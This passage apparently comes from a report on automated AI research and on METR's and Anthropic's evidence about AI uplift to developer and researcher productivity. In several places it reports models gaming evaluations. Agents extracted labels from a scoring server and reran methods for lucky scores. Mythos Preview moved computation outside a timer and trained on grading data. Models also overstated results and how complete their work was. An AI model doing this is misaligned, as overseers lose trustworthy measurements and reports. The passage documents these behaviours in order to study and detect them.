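Another method, which scored 0.78, treated the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. It estimated how often the teacher is right on each kind of example and combined this with the student's own initial opinion. Suppose the student starts out thinking that answer A has a 70% chance of being the better one. The teacher picks B, and on examples like this the teacher is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

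$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61.$$

The student then trains on a label that gives A a 61% probability, instead of on the teacher's label, B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, A's probability would fall to 21%, and the label would favour B. The method repeats the calculation twice, each time using the newly trained student's predictions.

A method that scored 0.93 also used a test that needs no labels. It showed the student each pair of answers in both orders, because a student that always picks the first answer can't be judging quality. The method then made small random changes to the student's parameters and favoured those that made its choices confident and consistent across the two orders.

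Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

### Cheating on the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On two more datasets, the models had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the code data, agents ran tests on the programs to find out which were correct.

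Other agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent can submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the submission with the higher score contains the correct answer. Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. A limit on submissions suppressed them only when it was set at about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, and the team ran the main search on the chat data because it was the hardest to game.

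The agents received a score on the held-out chat data after every submission, and such repeated feedback can lead to overfitting even without cheating. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat higher than the method would get on fresh examples.

### Other datasets and a production model

To check for this, the researchers applied two of the agents' best chat methods to mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no new components. One method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where the best human-tuned method had recovered about half as much. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own initial predictions, which were poor for code.

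The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues, the team used the method based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78, well below the best result.

The method works only if the student model's initial judgments are useful, and Sonnet 4's were too weak on the production data. The researchers had asked it only for a one-letter answer, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped. One failed trial doesn't rule out all the methods at this scale, but there is no report that Anthropic used any of them to train a later Claude model.

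Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to production in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For every fault, the best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

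The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults that people had addressed. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their scores, although starting directions had helped in April. This may be because the newer agents began with a shared survey of the literature.

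In the test closest to production, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. Both figures come from the automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so its result may overstate the real improvement.

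Cheating was rarer in this study, where a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. Two-thirds of those were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

In these studies an agent could succeed through good ideas, good coding or a large number of attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried in *TasteVal* to isolate one part of research judgement they call taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

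Their benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing pre-training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The researchers keep the details secret to keep them out of future training data, but they published a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. That task is to produce 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pages include spam and menus, and some languages have a hundred times as much text as others.

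The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 runs the code and reports back. The 24 human experts worked with the same agent, so programming skill gave neither people nor models an advantage. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and five days to use them. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but each was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

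The main measure is how efficiently a model uses computing power compared with the best expert. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2×. If the model's final score is one that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25×. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary.

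The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured as improvement over a naive solution, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because progress slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 11% higher at every point reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2×. A modest improvement in results can therefore produce a large saving in computing power, so a 2× multiplier doesn't mean that the model's final result is twice as good.

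The experts were still better at deciding which results to trust. The strongest ones first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

More thinking seemed to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, though the confidence interval includes no gain.

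A language model also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most were standard recipes with tuned settings or new combinations of known techniques. The classifier found no structurally new components in these submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. It found none in the human submissions either, of which 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% modified a known technique. TasteVal therefore shows that a model can beat experts on these tasks without a structurally new component, but it can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

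### Choosing the next step in 129 sessions

Anthropic tested a narrower kind of judgement using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before the work got back on track. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

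Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64% figure by about 8 points either way.

The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. It left out moments when the researcher chose well and the model might have gone wrong. Even with this advantage, Mythos Preview failed to beat the human choice in 36% of cases. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison, and uses the human choices mainly as a fixed standard for comparing models with each other.

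The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, and nobody tested whether the models' suggestions would have worked. If the judge's bias is about the same for every Claude model, though, the rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement.

### Longer and more open-ended tests

An outside organisation, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. Solving it required five key insights that the organisation's researchers had already found. Mythos Preview found four, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, implement and test those four. The estimate is rough because people had attempted only a simpler version of the problem.

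Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight and didn't complete the task. The testers said this was partly because it had little time, and partly because it was bad at telling which of its ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They added that the problem may have been unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

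Anthropic saw a similar problem in its own use of the model. After speeding up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which re-timed identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best time, even though it had written down a slower, stable figure in its notes.

Newer models still have weaknesses of this kind. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below experts on METR's two tests of judgement. METR's definition of judgement includes foresight, predicting results and finding ways to check one's own progress. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading-edge projects lasting several weeks, though it would speed up researchers noticeably. The assessment was preliminary. METR had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores and an interview with a staff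 member. Anthropic also observed that Mythos 5.1 often presents guesses as facts when they could easily be checked, and exaggerates how complete its work is.

### Why a model can beat experts and still lack judgement

Much of the difference between these results comes from feedback. The weak-to-strong agents could get a score at any time, and so could the models in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by removing the validation data and scores from four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14× to 0.06×. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts had been able to see their own scores.

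Without scores, the models had to create their own tests, one of the skills METR lists. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

Running a whole project is harder than choosing one good next step, because a bad early decision can waste everything that follows. If a project needs 20 good decisions in a row and a model makes each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time. Models that notice their mistakes will do better than this, so overconfidence is especially harmful in longer projects because it makes models less likely to notice them.

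Anthropic argues that running many cheap experiments might make up for weak judgement. This is plausible for the weak-to-strong problem, where each training run took less than two hours, but much less so for changes to pre-training, which are far more expensive to test.

People framed the question in every one of these tests. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether the model would have picked one worth solving.

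The importance of this human contribution is easy to overlook. In their first weeks using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff credited it with major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

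## METR's trials and surveys of developer productivity

The Anthropic staff who overestimated Mythos Preview's research contributions made a mistake that METR had already measured in programmers. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had cut their time by about 20%. The tools have since changed so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters because much of the evidence on researcher uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

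### The 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on it. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

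Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a weakness of several earlier studies, which had measured productivity by counting lines of code or proposed changes. AI can raise those counts by padding the code or splitting one job into several. Other studies had timed people on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server, but the training data for AI models probably included many similar programs.

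The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any revisions after another developer had reviewed the code. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1.$$

On the raw averages, $S$ was 34%. However, the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' own estimates. Correcting for this reduced $S$ to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

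At that rate, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the study they thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were further off, as economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning specialists 62. The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, so they mostly erred in judging the effect of AI.

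### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the rest.

Four of the five factors concern how well AI could do in projects that the developers knew well. The developers lost more time on tasks they had much experience with. Much of what they knew was unwritten, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older software, and the AI tools lacked that knowledge. Developers also said the tools did worse in large, complicated codebases. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and doing the work himself.

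METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also spent time writing prompts.

The fifth explanation is overoptimism. Developers could have stopped using AI, but they didn't notice that it was slowing them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a sensible reason to use it even if the work took longer.

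The trial had only 16 developers. Its confidence interval barely excludes zero, and its comparisons between kinds of task are weaker still. Few programmers know their code as well as these developers did. METR agrees, and says its result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

Critics also blamed inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Kwa, a METR researcher, still attributes part of the gap between belief and measurement to inexperience.

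The developers may also have done more on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of estimated work when they had it, and if the extra code was useful, the slowdown overstates their loss of productivity. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, when under this explanation they should have slowed down more.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This problem became much more serious later. He also warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

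### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time on tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

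Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect, and METR considers both unreliable because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest time savings were often missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

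Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 3.8 hours and the other three to one hour. All ten take 40 hours without AI and 29.6 with it, a saving of 26%. But the developer doesn't want to risk spending four hours on a one-hour job, so he keeps those three tasks out of the trial, which then reports a saving of only 5% on the remaining seven. The coin flip can't correct this error, because it only makes the tasks done with AI similar to those done without it among the seven he submitted.

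If a colleague also has ten four-hour tasks and AI cuts each to 1.6 hours, the true saving across both developers is 43%. If she refuses to join the trial, the measured saving is still 5%.

Unfinished tasks can bias the result in the same way. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that go slowest without AI, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

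Agents also made time harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers said their code differed in quality between the two conditions, or that they now chose different kinds of work because of AI.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, though its author doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess.

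These problems have no easy fix. METR considered randomly choosing which developers could use AI, instead of which tasks they could use it for. Developers could then no longer withhold selected tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. Shorter trials with better pay might help, as might giving everyone the same task.

### The May 2026 survey

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half regularly used Claude Code. The survey used a convenience sample, drawn largely from GitHub, academic directories, social media and METR's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

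One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. Three asked about value in different ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

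The medians for value ranged from 1.4× to 2×, compared with 3× for speed, and the answers were only roughly consistent. Someone who said they would have needed two months without AI should also have said that half the value would have remained without it, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and predicted 2.5× for March 2027. The 1.3× figure is close to what developers believed in METR's trial, which took place in early 2025. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25×, but METR measured a slowdown equivalent to 0.84×. The survey and the trial involved different people, and speed isn't the same as value, so the trial doesn't show that the survey is wrong by the same amount.

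METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 trial made the staff's answers more accurate, though they may have overreacted to it. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that was better described as an increase in quantity than in value.

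Respondents seem to want the tools badly. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because much of the value goes to employers rather than workers.

### Time saved on work nobody would have done

METR had expected an even larger difference between speed and value. In one example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would otherwise take 30 times as long. Without AI, the week's work would take $0.9+0.1\times30=3.9$ weeks. The academic can truthfully report a 3.9× speedup, even though the week produced only a small website in exchange for slightly less of all other work.

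METR's rule that uplift in value lies between uplift on the old tasks and uplift on the new ones also works in hours, as Cunningham and Whitfill show in *Formal Uplift* (2026). Suppose a job takes $t_0$ hours without AI and $t_1$ hours with it, and a person does it $x_0$ times before AI arrives and $x_1$ times afterwards. If the person spends time sensibly and we measure value in hours, then

$$(t_0-t_1)\,x_0\;\le\;\text{gain}\;\le\;(t_0-t_1)\,x_1.$$

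The left side counts only the time saved on jobs the person was already doing, while the right side counts every new job as if it had been worth doing at the old speed.

One of the two researchers started making personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the time an app took, but not by enough for him to bother. Suppose, for illustration, that an app takes 100 hours without AI and one hour with it, and he goes from making none to making five. By the formula, his gain is between 0 and 495 hours. But if he could already have made an app in 20 hours with an older tool and chose not to, even the most useful one was worth less than 20 hours to him. He therefore gained less than 19 hours from each app and less than 95 from all five. Counting the full 495 hours saved would overstate his gain at least fivefold.

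Records of chatbot use have a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%, based on an 80% time saving across about 11% of work. METR thinks this is probably too high. Claude may translate a paragraph in a fifth of the time a person needs, but people bring it the paragraphs it handles well, and the saving may not extend to the rest of a translator's job.

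### Newer trials and studies of output

METR returned to randomised trials in November 2026 with a pilot that gave everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

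Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. With this design, however, the 1.8× compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has a clear numerical score and gives quick feedback, conditions in which agents do unusually well, so a pilot on this one task can't establish a gain for research in general.

Trials in ordinary workplaces have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, cites experiments that gave randomly chosen developers access to AI in their normal jobs. Some found no significant difference in the number of code changes developers merged, and one found a significant increase. One difficulty is that researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted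 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, while a typical study used five.

Larger studies without random assignment suggest that much of the extra code never becomes extra software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers asked for more revisions, which limited the gain in output.

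### What this says about frontier laboratories

The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects productivity at leading AI laboratories today. Their staff use newer models every day, and much of their experimental code is probably younger and less tightly controlled than a ten-year-old public project. The developers in METR's trial also worked on small, defined tasks. They didn't have to choose which experiment to run or wait for chips to run it on, so even a perfect repeat of the trial would leave out much of what determines how much AI speeds up researchers.

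The survey comes closer to measuring how much AI speeds up AI progress, because it included researchers and asked about value to their employers. But METR acknowledges that this value is only a proxy for faster progress. The respondents also may not resemble the staff of an AI lab.

The gap between perceived and measured speed is a stronger reason for caution about laboratories' own surveys, including Anthropic's. METR recommends that companies ask about value and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. However, the 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both beliefs and experimental measurements from the same people, so researchers can't simply use its error to correct survey answers from 2026.

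Better evidence may exist inside the laboratories, but outsiders can't see most of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret even the full evidence.

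## Anthropic's tests and internal measurements

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence it showed METR, but it publishes other evidence, mostly in its system cards, which report safety tests of each new model. Some of the scores are very high. In June 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 made a kernel run 431 times as fast as the starting version. Anthropic also publishes figures on how much its staff produce, and it regularly assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. It has concluded that AI has not, though it has become less confident of this.

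### The timed tasks

Anthropic used small, well-defined research tasks to rule out the danger that a model could greatly speed up AI research, because a model that failed at them probably couldn't. For each task, the company equated certain scores with a number of hours of skilled human work.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Human work needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
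| Speeding up a kernel | 252× | 399× | 431× | 40 hours for 300× |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 16.5× | 60.8× | 69.6× | 4–8 hours for 4× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 40 hours for 5.3 |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 4 hours for 12 |
| Writing a compiler (hard tests passed) | 69% | 77% | 85% | 40 hours for 90% |

For the training task, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. An attempt's score is the original training time divided by the fastest time Claude achieved. Anthropic averages the scores from about 30 attempts for this task but reports the best speedup for the kernel task, which makes the kernel figure look better.

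The kernel score also depends heavily on the scaffold. Anthropic measured 190× for Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold raised the score almost as much as replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos 5 did.

### Why the multiples are so large

The speedup on the kernel task is as large as 431-fold because the task starts from a very slow program. Training a large model has not sped up by nearly that much. A 431-fold speedup there would cut a year-long run to less than a day.

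Suppose the original kernel takes 1,000 milliseconds. On Anthropic's scale, an hour of human work achieves a 4× speedup, which cuts the time to 250 milliseconds. Eight hours achieves 200×, or 5 milliseconds, and 40 hours achieves 300×, or 3.3 milliseconds. Mythos 5's 431× speedup would cut the time to 2.3 milliseconds. Almost all of the time saved is waste that a skilled engineer would remove in a day. Mythos 5's kernel is 1.44 times as fast as the one an engineer would have after 40 hours, which is impressive and a much better guide to the model's skill than 431×.

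More generally, suppose a good program needs time $n$ to do a job and the starting program wastes an additional time $w$. Removing all the waste gives a speedup of

$$\frac{n+w}{n}=1+\frac{w}{n}.$$

The same skill at removing wasted work gives a 100× speedup when the waste is 99 times the necessary work, but only 1.02× when specialists have already reduced the waste to 2% of the necessary work. Training code at a leading laboratory is much closer to the second case. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

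Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a speedup of 32.6× on Anthropic's small training program. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already been improving the code for almost two years, it cut the training time by about 1.5%.

Anthropic warns against reading the speedup it measures as a real-world training speedup, and recommends using it to compare models with one another and with a person on the same task. On identical hardware, the average speedup rose from about 4× for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 69.6× for Mythos 5 a year later.

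Anthropic describes Claude as having become superhuman at this kind of work, but the comparison with people is weaker because its human figure covers at most eight hours. Anthropic's estimate for a person on the kernel task rises from 4× after one hour to 200× after eight. A person's score on the training task might also rise steeply after the first day, but Anthropic gives no estimate for longer efforts.

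### Measurement errors and the end of the suite

Anthropic has had trouble measuring even these simple tasks. In June 2026 it reported a bug that had affected every past run of the training task. Training time depended on the test machine's processor, and different runs had used different types. The company standardized the processor type and retested its recent models.

| Model | Speedup in an earlier system card | Listed in June 2026 as published | June 2026 re-run |
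|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.53× | 22.33× | 35.52× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 42.42× | 60.81× |

Sonnet 4.6's first figure was a misprint, identical to Opus 4.5's score. Opus 4.6's 34× came from an April re-run, after Anthropic found that its software had been limiting some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why it first published 51.91× for Mythos Preview and later listed 42.42×.

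Mythos 5's score is 64% higher than Mythos Preview's listed value of 42.42×, but only 14% higher than its re-run value, a difference Anthropic calls moderate. Sonnet 4.6 had originally scored about a quarter below Opus 4.6, but scored 16% above it in the re-run. The long-term rise is far larger than any of these errors, but small gaps between successive models are weak evidence of improvement.

The score measures persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7, which averaged 50.7×. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically did one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

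Mythos Preview also cheated. The evaluator timed one function, and the model moved all the relevant computation into another function that ran outside the timer, so the timed function only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the data the evaluator used for grading and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded attempts with such problems from the final scores, and people checked every attempt with a top score.

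A bigger problem was that the suite had become too easy. By June, Mythos 5 had passed the highest human thresholds on every task except the compiler. Passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can run a research project, though failing them would have been reassuring. Anthropic no longer gave the results significant weight in its risk assessments, and it didn't run the tasks for Mythos 5.1 in September.

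### Code, output and self-reports

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the release of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers this count conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

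The 80% is a share of lines of code, so it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and then lets Claude write all of it, every line counts as Claude's.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code. Staff don't fully agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

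Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years saved would exaggerate their value.

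Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when it polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4×. That is higher than the 3× METR's respondents gave for speed and at least twice what they gave for value, but Anthropic's staff had a newer model and probably more practice with it.

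Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people may not have thought carefully about the question and partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate the benefit. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many technical staff do their core work several times faster. In its assessment in the Mythos 5.1 system card, METR also suspects that the staff overestimated. Nobody has timed these researchers with and without Mythos Preview, so the size of the error is unknown.

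Some evidence goes beyond self-reports. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions count as successes, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

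### A doubling of the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. According to Anthropic, a model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. AI would also cross the threshold if it sped up the company's progress enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one.

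Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI causes. A laboratory that hires more people or buys more chips may also progress faster, but that doesn't start a feedback loop in which better models build even better ones. Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than twice the staff or twice the productivity per person, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It therefore doesn't treat doubled productivity as doubled progress.

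The threshold is an early warning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, quotes the company as worrying most about automation that compounds, which might multiply the resources behind AI development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year, far more than a doubling. By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and to log all critical AI development work so that AI can check it for threats.

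In April, Anthropic used its staff's productivity estimates to work out how close it was to doubling the pace of progress. The geometric mean of the estimates was about 4×, but the company put the overall progress multiplier below 2× because testing promising ideas at scale still requires computing power. It estimated that staff would need to become roughly ten times more productive again to reach 2×.

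This estimate implies how little Anthropic thinks progress depends on productivity alone. Suppose progress rises as researcher output to the power $a$. If 40× the output gives 2× the progress, then

$$40^a=2,\qquad a\approx0.19.$$

Under the same rule, an output of 4× gives a progress multiplier of $4^{0.19}$, or about 1.3×. With the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt and Kwa use, the same 4× gives about 2.1×, just over the threshold. If the staff's true uplift was only 2×, even the higher exponent gives about 1.5×. Anthropic's conclusion is fairly safe if its researchers overestimated their uplift as much as METR's work suggests they might have. If the 4× was accurate, the conclusion depends on an exponent that the company hasn't published.

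By June, Anthropic was describing its internal measures as "well short" of a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It was seeing a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than research judgement. The measures are mostly secret, although the company publishes a capability index that it uses to look for sudden changes in the trend.

### Major contributions that turned out smaller

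Part of the case against a doubling is that Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, credit also became harder to assign once investigators had reconstructed the full timeline.

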